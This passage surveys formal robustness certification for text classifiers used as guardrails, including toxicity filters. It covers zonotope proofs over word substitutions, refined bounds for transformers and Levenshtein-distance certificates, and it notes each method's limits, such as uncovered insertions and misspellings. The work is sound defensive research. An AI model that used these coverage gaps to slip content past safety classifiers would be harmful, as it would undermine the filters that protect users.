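Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, applied such a proof to an entire toxicity classifier a year before Kezins and colleagues presented theirs as the first formal analysis of guardrails. They first trained word embeddings so that interchangeable toxic words lay close together, then trained a small transformer with three blocks on top. For each test sentence, they searched for the largest ε for which they could prove that the classifier's decision stays the same when every coordinate of every word's embedding changes by up to ε. They tracked these changes through the network with zonotopes, which are shapes like boxes with slanted sides that capture some of the dependence between numbers. If every listed substitute for every word lies within ε of the original, the proof covers all combinations of substitutions.

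The classifier was 95% accurate, and half of the 50 test sentences received a certificate. The guarantee applies to texts, but it is narrow. The substitutes were the 50 nearest neighbours of each toxic word in the trained embeddings, and some were unrelated words or word fragments. The proof also assumes a fixed number of tokens, so it doesn't cover padding or misspellings that split a word into more tokens.

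Proofs become harder as networks get deeper. In a related test, models predicted people's salaries, and the method checked whether words for gender could change the prediction. It certified 90% of sentences for a model with eight blocks but only 12% for one with ten, though both models were 88% accurate. The larger model may have been less fair or just harder to verify, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chen, Ladner and colleagues left out BERT because they considered verifying it intractable.

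Tighter bounds help to some extent. In the earlier example, the product of q and k is also at most k, which gives 0.1 instead of 0.9. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses an optimiser to choose a mixture of two such bounds for each product. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, this enlarged the certified region by up to 3.6 times compared with a method that always uses the same bound. But the tests changed only one word's embedding at a time, and did not check whether the certified regions contained any other word's embedding.

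None of these proofs covers insertions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does, by measuring changes in Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Its classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply small filters along the text and add up the results over all positions, so one edit directly affects only the results near it. Let m be the lead of a text's top label over another. Multiplying together a limit for each layer gives a Lipschitz constant G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change m, so the text keeps its label after fewer than m/G edits.

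They trained the networks to keep G small, and each certificate needs only one run of the network. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and certified against one character edit for 38.8% of texts, and against two edits for 13.9%. Appending a 60-character sentence takes 60 edits, far more than these results cover.
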